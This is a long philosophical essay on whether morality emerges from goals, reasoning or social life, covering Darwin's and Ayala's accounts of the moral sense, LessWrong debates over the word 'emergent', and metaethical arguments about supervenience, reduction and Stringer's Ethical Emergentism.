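# Whether morality emerges from goals, intelligence or social life, and how the claim could be tested

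## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The claim that morality emerges means that it arises, without anyone inventing it or handing it down, in any system that meets certain natural conditions. Its defenders, who include philosophers, biologists and writers on internet forums, disagree about the conditions. Some think having goals is enough, while others say the same of reasoning well or of living among similar creatures. The best-known version combines reasoning with social life. Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with well-marked social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed as far, or nearly as far, as that of humans. In the second edition (1874), he added that the social instincts include the affections between parents and offspring.

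### Darwin's two ingredients

Darwin used the term "social instincts" for the instincts that lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and help them, for example by warning them of danger or picking thorns out of their fur. These feelings extend only to members of the animal's own group, not to the whole species.

For Darwin, intellect contributes reflection, since an animal with a good enough memory cannot help going back over what it did and why. He reasoned that most strong desires, such as hunger, are brief and hard to recall vividly once satisfied, while attachment to the group is always present. So a man who stole food because he was hungry will later compare a faint memory of hunger with a sympathy that has not faded, and the comparison will hurt. Darwin took conscience to be this looking back together with the resolve to act differently next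 time.

Darwin's best illustration is a swallow. In late autumn the urge to migrate overcomes the mother bird, and she leaves a late brood to die in the nest. If she had the mental capacity to keep picturing the chicks in the cold, she would feel an agony of remorse when she reached the south. This imagined swallow has the same instincts as the real one and differs only in memory and imagination.

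In Darwin's account, once animals can talk, the group can express what it wants from each member, and common opinion becomes the main guide to conduct. Darwin thinks opinion has this power only because sympathy makes each member care what the others think. Finally, habit strengthens both sympathy and obedience to the group's wishes.

In Darwin's account, neither social feeling nor intellect is enough for morality on its own. He credited many animals with social feeling, and even agreed with the naturalist Louis Agassiz that dogs have "something very like a conscience". But he reserved the term "moral being" for a creature that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think that any of the lower animals could. Nobody calls it moral when a Newfoundland dog pulls a child out of the water. A man who can reason but has no sympathy,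 and whose bad desires stay strong when he recalls them, is held back only by fear of punishment and a calculation of his own long-run interest. Darwin called such a person "essentially a bad man" and did not suggest that greater intelligence would make him better.

The word "inevitably" is stronger than Darwin's evidence. He had one species with an undoubted moral sense, anecdotes about baboons, dogs and cattle, and a theory of regret that seems to rely a good deal on introspection. He hedged accordingly, calling the proposition that contains the word only highly probable.

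### The moral capacity and the moral code

Darwin expected other clever social animals to arrive at some sense of right and wrong, but not at human morals; his example was the hive-bee. In *The Difference of Being Human*, the biologist Francisco Ayala (2010) developed this into a general distinction between the moral capacity, which is the ability to judge conduct right or wrong, and a moral code, which is the set of rules used to judge it. He compares this to language, where biology explains why people can speak but not why one person speaks Spanish and another Chinese. He thinks much of the quarrel over whether morality is biological comes from scientists who mean the capacity arguing with philosophers who mean the code. He sees codes as largely products of culture, though inherited dispositions such as parental care influence their content, and a few rules, such as those against killing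 and stealing, may be universal.

Ayala traces the capacity for morality to three abilities: anticipating the consequences of one's actions, making value judgements, and choosing between alternatives. He treats foresight as the most basic. Pulling a trigger is open to moral judgement only because the person with the gun can foresee that the bullet will kill someone. In his account, natural selection favoured foresight for other reasons, including toolmaking, since a toolmaker must see an object as a means to a future end. Morality emerged as a by-product, or exaptation. An earlier paper of his, *The Biological Roots of Morality*, described the three abilities as necessary and jointly sufficient.

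That is a bolder claim than Darwin's, although Ayala presents his view as Darwin's own. His list omits social instinct, but his definition of moral behaviour brings it back by requiring people to take account "in a sympathetic way" of how their actions affect others. None of the three abilities supplies that sympathy, since a planner without it could foresee, evaluate and choose as well as anyone. Ayala could reply that the planner still has the capacity for moral behaviour and merely doesn't use it, but such a capacity involves much less than Darwin's conscience, which causes pain. Whether intellect can produce morality without any prior concern for others is one of the main points on which versions of the emergence claim differ.

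### Behaviour, practice and facts

The word "morality" also runs together three things that might emerge: cooperative behaviour, moral practice and moral facts.

Cooperative behaviour is conduct that helps others, whatever causes it. Ayala distinguishes biological altruism, in which an animal's genes dispose it to help another to its own disadvantage, from moral altruism, in which the helper acts out of regard for the other. Social insects show biological altruism without intending to help. Moral practice requires more than cooperation. It consists of the norms, judgements, feelings and sanctions by which a group regulates conduct. A norm is a standard that members follow, expect of one another and enforce. An anthropologist can describe a moral practice completely without endorsing any of it. Moral facts, if there are any, are facts about what is right or wrong regardless of what a group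 believes.

A moral practice can exist without matching moral facts, as duelling shows. European gentlemen once held that an insulted man ought to fight. Those who refused out of fear lost the respect of their equals, and Darwin had no doubt that many of them suffered agonies of shame. Duelling had every element of a moral practice, but that doesn't show that these men really ought to have shot at one another.

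Darwin reports a crueller case, which he heard second-hand from Landor, a magistrate in Western Australia. A man on Landor's farm whose wife had died of disease believed he owed it to her to kill a woman of a distant tribe. Landor threatened him with prison for life. The man stayed for some months, grew thin and complained that he could not rest or eat. Then he disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health, and his other wife told Landor that he had done the killing. A colonial official's anecdote is poor evidence about anybody's customs, but the example only has to be possible. If killing an innocent stranger is wrong, it was wrong there too, however sincere the man's sense of duty and however firmly his community supported the rule. If it was right, something other than the community's support must have made it right.

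Philosophers have given several reasons for distinguishing moral practice from moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, a survey of work on what moral claims mean and what could make them true, notes that the power to enforce a command does not by itself make it legitimate. It also presents David Hume's point that plain facts cannot entail an "ought" without an evaluative premise. Even a full description of the duelling code, including the snubs and the shame, contains no such premise. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore argued that a person can know that an act conforms to the rules in force and still ask, without confusion, whether it is good. His critics reply that conforming to the rules and being good may still be the same property, thought of in two ways.

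A conventionalist will reject the separation between moral practice and moral facts. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon suggests that people set up principles of justice because each of them would otherwise be at the mercy of the rest. On this kind of view, facts about right and wrong are no more mysterious than facts about what is legal or polite, and a group that developed the practice would also establish the facts. The usual answer is that conventions differ from place to place, and that a convention seems to give people a reason to obey only if it is just, reasonable or otherwise good, which requires a standard outside the convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not regard this answer as decisive, and conventionalists have replies to it. But they still need an argument that moral practices establish moral facts, because evidence that groups develop such practices does not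 show this.

Darwin is hard to place on this question. He wrote that "ought" seems merely to imply awareness of a rule of conduct, however the rule arose, and by that definition the duellist really ought to have fought. Yet he also wrote of men who suffer for breaking the law of honour even when the breach accords with "true morality", and of customs that work against the welfare of mankind. He needed a standard outside the customs themselves to make these judgments, and he proposed the general good of the community. His account of how the moral sense arose does not prove that this is the right standard.

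### Goal-directed, sapient and social systems

Versions of the claim differ both in the kind of system they start from and in what they say will emerge from it. A goal-directed system adjusts its behaviour to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances. A sapient system is a goal-directed system that can also reason about its own goals, foresee consequences and compare alternatives. These abilities are similar to Ayala's three. A social system is a group of goal-directed systems in which each one's success depends partly on what the others do. Six cases show how these properties combine.

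| Case | Goal-directed? | Sapient? | Social? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | Loosely |
| Ant colony | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imagined machine | Yes | Yes, to any degree | Only if it has equals |

The thermostat's only function is to keep a room at one temperature through warm and cold weather. A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* does more. It compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a moment ago and changes direction more often when the concentration is falling. An ant colony is goal-directed at two levels. Each ant pursues food or repairs a tunnel, and the colony as a whole keeps itself supplied and housed, although no ant has a plan for the colony. Chimpanzees are a borderline case for sapience. Darwin thought an ape could form "an artful plan to plunder a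 garden", but planning a raid is not the same as asking whether one's goals are worth having. The machine at the bottom of the table comes from a philosophical thought experiment. Its best-known form is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent of great ability whose only final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible.

These cases vary in two separate properties, sociality and sapience. Ants are intensely social but not sapient, while the machine may be sapient and entirely alone. Humans are both social and sapient, so we cannot tell from human morality alone which property produced it.

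If goals alone are enough for morality to emerge, the claim applies even to a thermostat, and its defenders must either explain why a thermostat does not count or accept that it has a moral side. If reasoning is required, the claim applies to humans, perhaps to chimpanzees, and to machines that reason. If morality emerges from social life, where it begins depends on what is supposed to emerge. Ant colonies already show cooperative behaviour. Moral practice requires creatures that can at least expect things of one another and object when they do not get them, which rules out ants on most views and leaves chimpanzees in dispute. Darwin's own thesis applies to any social species that reaches the human level of intellect.

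### Supervenience and two kinds of emergence

Three technical terms describe how a higher-level property can depend on a lower-level one. The most modest is supervenience, in which one family of properties cannot differ without some difference in another. A picture on a screen supervenes on its dots because the picture cannot change unless some of the dots do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, properties of family A strongly supervene on properties of family B if and only if, necessarily, whatever has a property F in A also has some property G in B, and necessarily anything with G has F. The same F may rest on different Gs in different cases, as the same headache may accompany different brain states. Supervenience describes only a pattern of variation and leaves open why the pattern holds.

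A weakly emergent property belongs to a whole, is absent from its parts and follows from their interactions, though often it can be derived only by working through those interactions. In traffic, for example, each driver slows down when the car in front is close and speeds up when the road clears. With enough cars on the road, a jam forms and moves backwards along the motorway, although every car in it is moving forwards. The jam results entirely from how drivers respond to the distances between cars. Still, there may be no quicker way to predict where it will be in ten minutes than to simulate the cars' movements step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau makes the lack of a short cut part of his definition, under which the property can be derived from earlier facts about the parts, but only by going through every step.

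Strong emergence is a much larger claim. A strongly emergent property depends on the parts, but nobody could deduce it from them even in principle, and it has causal powers of its own. C. D. Broad gave the classic statement in 1925, writing that the characteristic properties of certain wholes "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations. The usual candidate is consciousness. If the experience of seeing red is strongly emergent, a complete account of the neurons would leave it out, even though it affects what the person does. Many philosophers also put the contrast in terms of necessity. Once the dots that make up a picture are in place, the picture must be there too, whereas a strongly emergent property accompanies its base only because the laws of nature happen to connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports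 Brian McLaughlin's verdict that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for new powers of this kind, which defenders of strong emergence dispute.

If Darwin's account is right, the moral sense is weakly emergent, because he derives conscience from instinct, memory, language and habit without positing any extra power. Moral facts are harder to classify. Moore held that fundamental moral properties supervene on natural ones with the strictest necessity but are not natural properties. Supervenience is therefore compatible with the view that moral facts emerge, with the view that they reduce to something simpler, and with Moore's view that they do neither. Some writers doubt that the label "emergent" is informative.

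### Three theses

In 2013, commenters debated the claim on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. One summed up an opponent's position as the view that human-style ethics reliably emerges in anything capable of reason. The opponent, a pseudonymous commenter called PrawnOfFate, claimed to need only an argument that "a clear majority of rational minds converge" (*All of PrawnOfFate's Comments + Replies*).

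The summary is memorable and too loose to test. "Human-style ethics" might mean the capacity to make moral judgements or the code that humans happen to have. "Reason" is worse. Another participant suspected PrawnOfFate of measuring rationality by how well it led to an ethics already accepted, and on that measure the claim would be true by definition. The definition of a sapient system avoids this difficulty because it contains no moral terms. PrawnOfFate also made a different claim in the same discussions, that societies of rational agents need ethics to regulate their conduct, and that is a claim about living together rather than about reasoning. With goals added as a third starting point, the loose idea becomes three theses:

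- The thesis from goals: wherever there is a goal-directed system, there are facts about what it ought to do, and some of them are moral facts.
- The thesis from reasoning: any sapient system, whatever final goals it starts with, will come to accept the same basic moral claims if it reasons well enough, and will act on them.
- The thesis from social life: sapient systems that depend on one another, and none of which can simply impose its will on the rest, will develop a moral practice.

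The thesis that morality emerges from goals has to be about moral facts rather than moral behaviour, because a thermostat has a goal but does not blame or repent. The thesis that morality emerges from reasoning predicts both what a reasoner will believe and how it will act, and PrawnOfFate's critics attacked the step from belief to conduct. One of them objected that values are not claims, so a machine that maximises paperclips could believe every true proposition, including any true theorems of morality, and still go on making paperclips. A defender can weaken "any sapient system" to "most", as PrawnOfFate did, but then has to specify the population of minds that "most" refers to.

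The thesis from social life is the least specific about what a morality would contain, so a society of duellists would confirm it as well as a society of Quakers. It requires only that the agents need one another, whereas Darwin's account starts with animals that are fond of one another before any reasoning begins. The condition about imposing one's will is a reply to an objection from the same exchange, that an agent strong enough to force its values on a society has no reason to cooperate with it. PrawnOfFate thought that if anyone could build an artificial society of AIs, whether its members spontaneously evolved ethics would be a "very interesting and relevant datum". That result would bear most directly on the thesis from social life. Stronger evidence for the thesis from reasoning would be a single machine that reasoned its way to moral conduct with no equals and nothing to gain from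 cooperation.

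## How an emergent morality would differ from a reducible one

None of the three theses contains the word "emergent", and some people think they are better off without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argued in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*, that the word usually adds nothing. He suggested deleting it and checking whether the sentence loses any information. He held that "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" tells a reader no more about intelligence than the same sentence without "emergent", and that replacing the word with "magical" makes no difference either. He also thought the word did some harm, because people who accept "it emerges" as an answer stop asking how the thing works, even though they still can't predict anything new.

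Deleting "emergent" from "Morality is an emergent property of social agents" leaves "Morality is a property of social agents". A pseudonymous LessWrong writer, DragonGod, argued in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* that such a deletion loses information. On DragonGod's definition, a property is emergent if the parts do not have it to any degree and their interaction produces it. The reply compares "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a procedure that works by applying itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Nobody could write a sorting program from the word "recursive" alone, but it does narrow the search. Calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain also rules out even slight consciousness in any single neuron.

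Applied to morality, the definition implies that an agent on its own has no morality. Observation could refute this if "morality" means conscience, but not if it means norms, because a norm by definition needs a group. Darwin's swallow would feel remorse for her chicks even if no other swallow were watching, and a person who grew up without company and still felt remorse would be evidence against the claim that conscience arises only between agents.

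The usual objection is that nearly everything is emergent in this sense. One commenter on DragonGod's post noted that a brain weighs more than a kilogram though none of its neurons does, and that a house is habitable though its parts are not. Some definitions exclude such cases by requiring the new property to be "of a different kind" or "radically novel", but the commenter found these phrases as unclear as "emergent" itself. Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had already heard many defences of the word, each giving it a different meaning.

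*Is Emergence Magic?*, a later LessWrong post, argues that Yudkowsky ignored the leading defenders of emergence and attacked weaker versions of the idea. It describes an exchange in which someone offered superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials, as a perfect example of emergence, and Yudkowsky replied that non-superconductivity was emergent too. But neither an ordinary copper wire nor its pieces superconduct, so the whole wire has no new property. Likewise, if indifferent agents stay indifferent when they form a crowd, the crowd's amorality is not emergent.

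The best practical case for the word "emergent" in this debate came from a commenter who builds computers. A faster processor doesn't help if it doesn't fit the socket. Likewise, if a group's morality depends on how its members deal with one another, making each of them kinder or cleverer may not improve its norms. That claim is substantive and might be false, but it is just as clear when stated as "a group's norms depend on how its members interact", so Yudkowsky could accept it and still delete the word "emergent".

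The word "emergence" can also hide a shift from a modest claim to a bold one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the reality of emergence* distinguished two such claims about consciousness. The modest claim is that at least one way of connecting a hundred billion neurons produces a conscious system. The bold claim is that most ways do, so anyone who simulates randomly connected neurons and finds no consciousness must have used too few neurons or run the simulation too slowly. For morality, the modest claim is that some society of agents has a morality, which everyone already knows. The bold claim is that any large or complex enough society will develop one, and its defenders could always blame a failure on too few agents. The thesis that morality emerges from social life is also bold, but its defenders can't use that excuse because the thesis includes conditions other than size and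 complexity.

The computer scientist Danny Hillis (1988) suspected that emergence also appeals to people because it lets them believe in physical causes while denying that anyone could explain thought reductively. He wrote that it offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". People who say that morality emerges may likewise want it to have a natural origin without being explained away. Whether they can have both depends on how moral properties relate to natural ones.

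### Four accounts of one cruel act

Suppose that Albert beats his cat for fun, and that Jane sees him and judges the act wrong. Sinhababu (2018) discusses these two characters, whom he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Ethical Reductionism*. Suppose too that Jane is right, whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers who believe in moral facts of this kind are moral realists. The act also has natural properties, such as the force of the blows, the cat's pain and Albert's pleasure.

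Nearly everyone agrees that if a second beating matched the first in every natural respect, including its history and consequences, it would have to be wrong too. This is called the supervenience of the moral on the natural, and Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, thinks that no doctrine about the nature of morality has wider support. Realists disagree about why the second beating would have to be wrong.

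The simplest answer is that wrongness just is some natural property, such as causing needless suffering. The second beating is then wrong because it causes needless suffering, with nothing else to explain. Analytic reductionists think the identity follows from what "wrong" means, so people could discover it by reflection, as they can work out that a triangle has three sides. Moore objected that someone can see that an act causes needless suffering and still sensibly ask whether it is wrong, which has led many philosophers to abandon the analytic version. Heathwood reports the complaint that this objection proves too much. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief, and although people could always sensibly ask whether a justified true belief was knowledge, it took counterexamples to refute the definition.

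Synthetic reductionists identify wrongness with a natural property without claiming that "wrong" means the same as any description of that property, so Moore's argument in its original form does not apply to them. They compare wrongness to water, which turned out to be H2O although nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "water". One weakness of the comparison is that chemists could see and touch water before they investigated its composition, whereas nobody can collect samples of wrongness before making any moral judgements.

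A third group of realists holds that natural properties constitute wrongness without being identical to it, as clay constitutes a statue. The best-known members, Nicholas Sturgeon, David Brink and Richard Boyd, are called the Cornell realists because of their ties to Cornell. In this account, the blows, the pain and Albert's motive constitute the wrongness of his act, while different properties constitute the wrongness of a fraud. The second beating is wrong because it has the same natural properties as the first.

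Philosophers usually call this view non-reductive. *Realist ethical naturalism for ethical non-naturalists* (Stringer, 2017) argues that it is still reductive in a broad sense, which covers constitution as well as identity, because a statue is nothing over and above what it is made of. The statue comparison also helps the Cornell realists less than it seems to. Philosophers often deny that the statue is the clay because squashing the clay destroys the statue but not the clay. As Sinhababu points out, nobody could destroy a moral property and leave what constitutes it in the same way. To remove the wrongness from Albert's act, one would have to remove whatever made it wrong.

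Stringer defends strong emergence. He argues that the natural properties of the beating give rise to a new property, its wrongness, which is neither identical to them nor made up of them. The second beating is also wrong because the same natural properties must give rise to the same moral property. He still counts wrongness as natural because it would arise without gods or spirits.

Non-naturalists agree that wrongness is real and irreducible, but deny that it is a natural property and typically deny that it causes anything. They also accept that the second beating must be wrong, although critics say they cannot explain why. Non-naturalism differs little from strong emergence. *A Critical Assessment of Shafer-Landau's Ethical Non-Naturalism* (Moreland, 2023) argues that Russ Shafer-Landau, a self-described non-naturalist, relies on emergent moral properties even though he seldom if ever uses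 the term.

### One property, many forms

The main argument for constitution over identity is multiple realisation, the idea that the same higher-level property can rest on different lower-level ones. The Cornell realists borrowed it from Jerry Fodor's work on the mind. A human, a robot and an alien might all believe that philosophy is fun, but only the human has neurons, so the belief cannot be identical to any state of neurons.

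Brink gave two arguments against identifying moral properties with physical ones. The first is that moral properties could exist in a world with different basic ingredients. In a world of ghosts, it would be wrong for one ghost to torture another, so wrongness cannot be identical to anything in our physics. The second is that even in the actual world, wrong acts have nothing physical in common. Slavery and torture involve endlessly varied arrangements of matter, and Brink doubted that a property could be identical to an endless list of alternatives.

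Sinhababu answers that Brink looked for the identity at the wrong level. Moral theories usually concern pleasure, suffering, consent, or treating people merely as means, which belong to psychology or social science rather than particle physics. If wrongness is identical to causing needless suffering, it does not matter how many physical forms suffering can take. He argues by analogy that if physicists discovered that infinitely many arrangements of quarks could make up a proton, water would have infinitely many forms at the level of quarks but would still be H2O. Albert's cat and a tortured ghost can therefore suffer in physically different ways without being counterexamples to the identity.

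The remaining theories say that several unrelated things are wrong, or good. If both pleasure and knowledge are good in themselves, a reductionist seems forced to say that goodness is the property of being either pleasure or knowledge. Heathwood finds it more natural to think that goodness is something the two have in common. Sinhababu thinks goodness could turn out to be like jade. The name covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but discovering this did not show that there was no jade.

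This reply defeats Brink's argument if the list of alternatives is finite at the level of psychology, and Sinhababu knows of no moral theory on which it is infinite. But a longer list makes goodness look less like a single thing that people have reason to care about. Someone who thinks goodness is what pleasure and knowledge share will find "pleasure or knowledge" a poor substitute, even if it covers exactly the right cases.

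### Emergence in eight conditions

The strong emergentist has a different reason for rejecting identity, which is that moral properties seem too unlike natural ones. Stringer's theory is unusually explicit about what this requires. He counts a property P of a thing as emergent if and only if it meets eight conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. P is a real, objective property of the thing.
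2. The thing has more basic properties, B, that determine P, and P depends on B without B depending on P.
3. P is of a different kind from B.
4. P does not reduce to B.
5. P has effects.
6. Nobody could predict P from knowledge of B alone.
7. Nothing explains why P arises from B.
8. Nobody could deduce P from knowledge of B alone.

The conditions about prediction and deduction still allow some moral predictions. Someone who has learned that beatings of a certain kind are wrong can predict that the next one will be wrong too. Stringer calls a general statement that connects natural facts to wrongness a bridge law. On his view, no one can get from the natural facts to the wrongness without one, so even an observer who knew every natural fact about Albert and the cat could not work out that the act was wrong. This gives him an explanation of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

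Stringer refined the theory to exclude an odd case. Suppose that rightness is identical to maximising pleasure and that pleasure strongly emerges from brain activity. Rightness would then be emergent because pleasure is, even though it would be fully reducible to a natural property. Stringer therefore requires moral properties to emerge directly from whichever natural properties are their basis according to the correct moral theory. The resulting thesis, which he calls Ethical Emergentism, also holds that the emergence is instantaneous and that it is metaphysically necessary, meaning that it occurs in every possible world with the same natural properties.

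This emergence is instantaneous, so it does not depend on history. The act is wrong as soon as Albert strikes the cat, whether or not any society has ever condemned cruelty. Darwin's account of how a moral sense develops over generations could be entirely false and Ethical Emergentism true, or the reverse. The theory does not require complexity either. Critics might object that pain is bad in itself, and that no elaborate arrangement of parts makes it so. Stringer first replies that what is bad is a creature's being in pain, which is complex enough. But he adds that a moral property could emerge even from a single simple property, provided the two met the eight conditions. His theory therefore does not support the idea that morality appears once a system becomes complex enough.

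The claim of metaphysical necessity is the most unusual part of Stringer's view, since strong emergentists usually appeal only to the laws of nature. A link that depended only on those laws would be hard to accept in ethics, because it would allow a possible world in which an exact copy of Albert beats an exact copy of the cat, with the same pain and the same enjoyment, and does nothing wrong. Stringer avoids this by making the link hold in every possible world. Some philosophers object that emergence can only be a matter of natural law, and he replies that they are assuming what they need to prove.

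One could argue that if an act's wrongness is distinct from the suffering it causes and the motive behind it, it is puzzling that one could not exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* traces this puzzle to Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. The principle is controversial, and philosophers struggle even to state it in a form that is both interesting and plausible. Still, it explains why Heathwood finds it close to paradoxical that moral properties could be basic and yet unable to occur without other properties.

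Stringer admits that the only answer to why the natural properties of the beating give rise to wrongness is "It just does." His seventh condition requires that the connection have no explanation, and he regards this as a strength. He argues that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that the best place to stop is a relation that by its nature has no further explanation. He adds that his rivals' explanations stop in the same way, since nobody can explain why a thing is identical to itself.

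The comparison with identity is not quite fair. Once we know that water is H2O, we no longer need to ask why the two always occur together, because they are the same thing. The emergentist holds that wrongness is distinct from the natural properties that give rise to it, yet always accompanies them for no reason. He also needs many such connections, since cruelty gives rise to wrongness and so, presumably, does breaking a promise. The synthetic reductionist has to say which natural property wrongness is, and may have trouble finding evidence for the choice. The emergentist has the same difficulty and an unexplained necessity as well. Stringer could still be right if the other accounts have worse problems, and he allows that his theory's other merits might have to make up for this weakness.

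Ethical Emergentism passes Yudkowsky's deletion test. In Stringer's sense, "wrongness emerges from cruelty" implies that wrongness is neither identical to any natural feature of cruelty nor made up of such features, while "wrongness comes with cruelty" does not imply either of these things. The added claim is metaphysical, however, so Yudkowsky's other complaint still applies, because someone can accept the claim without expecting to observe anything different.

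### Jackson's argument from necessary coextension

Frank Jackson, a philosopher who defends analytic reductionism, argued in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that supervenience itself leads to identity. In simplified form, the argument for wrongness runs as follows:

1. Any two possible acts that match in every natural respect, including their circumstances, also match in every moral respect.
2. Every possible wrong act has a complete natural description. Call these descriptions N1, N2, N3 and so on, and let D be the property of fitting at least one of them.
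3. Every possible wrong act has D, because its own description is on the list. Every possible act that has D is wrong, because it matches some wrong act in every natural respect. So nothing could have wrongness without D, or D without wrongness. They are necessarily coextensive.
4. Necessarily coextensive properties are identical.
5. So wrongness is D, which is a natural property.

Albert's beating is one entry on the list, the tortured ghost is another (if ghosts count as natural), and there are infinitely many more. Multiple realisation does not directly block the argument, because the list already includes every possible form of wrongness. A critic can still say that D is too shapeless to count as a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the step requires "liberal assumptions about property types", and Brink would presumably reject that step because he would not identify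 a property with an infinite list.

Critics have mostly objected to premise 4. On a flat surface, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, and no triangle could be an exception. Yet these seem to be different properties, since only the first is about length. A defender of the premise will say that they are one property described in two ways. Campbell Brown gives a more general defence. He argues that we should believe in a property only if it helps explain something, and that it can do so only by distinguishing some possibilities from others. Necessarily coextensive properties distinguish the same possibilities, so he concludes that there is no reason to believe in both.

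Brown's defence assumes that explanation is entirely a matter of which possibilities are open, which many metaphysicians now doubt. Kit Fine used the example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, but the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way round. Moral properties show a similar asymmetry. Albert's act is wrong because of what it does to the cat, but it does not hurt the cat because it is wrong. Stringer uses this asymmetry to argue that moral properties are not identical to natural ones. If they were, the same property would both depend on itself and not depend on itself, which could hardly be true. A reductionist can reply that the dependence is between our descriptions of a single fact, and that the natural description is more informative.

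Stringer's claim of metaphysical necessity commits him to premise 1, so he has to reject premise 4, or at least the liberal view of properties in premise 2. An emergentist who relied only on laws of nature could reject premise 1 instead, but would then have to admit the possibility of a world where Albert's double is innocent. Gideon Rosen accepts a similar consequence when he gives up the strong form of supervenience to resist a related argument for reduction. Few philosophers would want to do the same just to keep calling morality "emergent".

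Jackson's argument shows that the agreed claim about supervenience is harder to reconcile with irreducible moral properties than it first appears. But it does not establish that moral properties are reducible, because premise 4 is at least as controversial as that conclusion.

### Kim's argument that emergent causes are redundant

Jaegwon Kim's argument is about effects, so it bears on Stringer's fifth condition. Kim developed it for mental properties, but philosophers have applied it to moral ones. Suppose that Jane shouts at Albert, and that the wrongness of what he did helped to cause the shout. The argument adds four premises:

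1. If a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
2. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time also causes it, unless the event is overdetermined, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
3. Overdetermination does not happen systematically.
4. Wrongness is not identical to any physical property.

Jane's shout is a movement of air, lungs and vocal cords. By the first premise, the physical state of the scene and of Jane's brain is enough to cause it. By the second and third, the shout has no other cause. Since wrongness is distinct from that physical state, it did not cause the shout.

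An emergentist could deny the first premise. The British emergentists of the early twentieth century did so, in effect, when they claimed that complex wholes exert forces of their own. David Papineau argues that if the mind or anything like it moved matter with special forces, physiologists should have found the effects, but detailed study of the body has revealed only familiar physical forces. Nobody has proved that physics is complete in this way, but a metaethical theory that requires it to be incomplete is at serious risk of being false.

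Another reply is that the argument would rule out too many causes. Beliefs, infections and interest rates are not properties of basic physics either, and Kim accepted that such properties must be identical to physical ones to have physical effects. Many philosophers conclude that the second premise is wrong. Reductionists in ethics should agree, because causing needless suffering is not a property in physics, and Kim's argument applies to it as well as to wrongness.

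Karen Bennett explains how the premise might fail. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if each could have occurred without the other and would still have produced the effect. The two marksmen's shots meet this condition. To apply it to Albert's act, we would have to ask whether Jane would still have shouted if the beating had kept all its natural properties but had not been wrong. If those properties make the act wrong with metaphysical necessity, this could not have happened, and the question has no useful answer. Wrongness and its natural basis would then not overdetermine Jane's shout.

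Stringer can therefore use this reply because he insists on metaphysical necessity, while an emergentist who relied only on natural law could not. But the reply fits constitution better than strong emergence. Bennett argues that a higher-level cause need not compete with its basis, which is easiest to believe when the higher-level property is nothing over and above the basis. Stringer wants moral properties to have powers "above and beyond" those of the natural ones. If the natural properties are already enough to make Jane shout, it is hard to see what the extra powers could contribute, and if they are not enough, physics is incomplete.

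### What wrongness might explain

Even if moral causes are possible, there may not be any. Non-naturalists accept the same necessary connection between natural and moral properties but deny that moral properties cause anything. Defenders of moral causes therefore offer examples. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord claims that honesty produces trust and justice wins allegiance, and that nobody can state these regularities without moral terms. Brink argues that the injustice of apartheid explains the protests against the South African government better than any particular law does, since a different set of unjust laws would have provoked similar protests.

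Sinhababu asks what such explanations add to psychology. Psychology deserves its own vocabulary because it covers cases that neuroscience does not, such as the behaviour of robots. To deserve the same status, irreducible moral properties would have to explain something that psychology cannot. Justice would do this if it won the loyalty of creatures without beliefs and desires, or of people whose beliefs and desires gave them no reason to be loyal. But being just to amoebas and bees does not make them loyal, and there is no sign that justice wins over such people either. People who profit from injustice often side with the unjust, as we would expect from what they want.

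Sinhababu treats apartheid similarly. He argues that people protested because they regarded the system as unjust. If everyone, including its victims, had come to regard it as just, the moral explanation would implausibly still predict protest. Brink could respond that people regarded apartheid as unjust partly because it was, which is a version of the dispute between Harman and Sturgeon over whether moral facts explain moral beliefs. Sinhababu's argument is strongest against the view that moral properties have their own separate influence on events. It is weaker against the view that injustice consists of poverty, humiliation and exclusion, all of which plainly affect people. An identity theorist has an even simpler reply. If wrongness is the same thing as causing pain, and the cat's pain caused Jane's disapproval, then wrongness caused her disapproval.

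Some defenders of moral causation point to effects within morality. If Albert had wrongly beaten his neighbour's cat, he would owe the neighbour compensation, but not if the beating had been innocent, so the wrongness of one act makes a difference to what he ought to do next. It is doubtful that this is causation, because it can be explained by the moral principle that people should make up for the harm they wrongly do, which a non-naturalist can accept. Even if it is causation, Sinhababu thinks naturalists should reject any supposed science whose special properties explain only one another, since by that standard they would also have to accept a realm of spirits that never affected our world.

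Moral properties might have a role that isn't causal. The wrongness of beating the cat can explain why Jane's anger is fitting, even if its cries and her sympathy fully explain why she feels angry. Realists of every kind can accept this, so it doesn't support emergentism in particular. But it matters for any theory of how morality arises, because if moral facts justify moral reactions without causing them, those reactions could have the same history whether or not the facts existed.

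### What each kind of emergence predicts

Weak emergence is compatible with reduction. A traffic jam, for example, consists entirely of cars and their movements. Suppose people in Albert's village start to reproach those who hurt animals, and villagers then begin to avoid anyone who has been reproached. After some years, nearly everyone treats animals gently and expects others to. This norm is weakly emergent, and it likewise consists entirely of what the villagers do, feel and expect.

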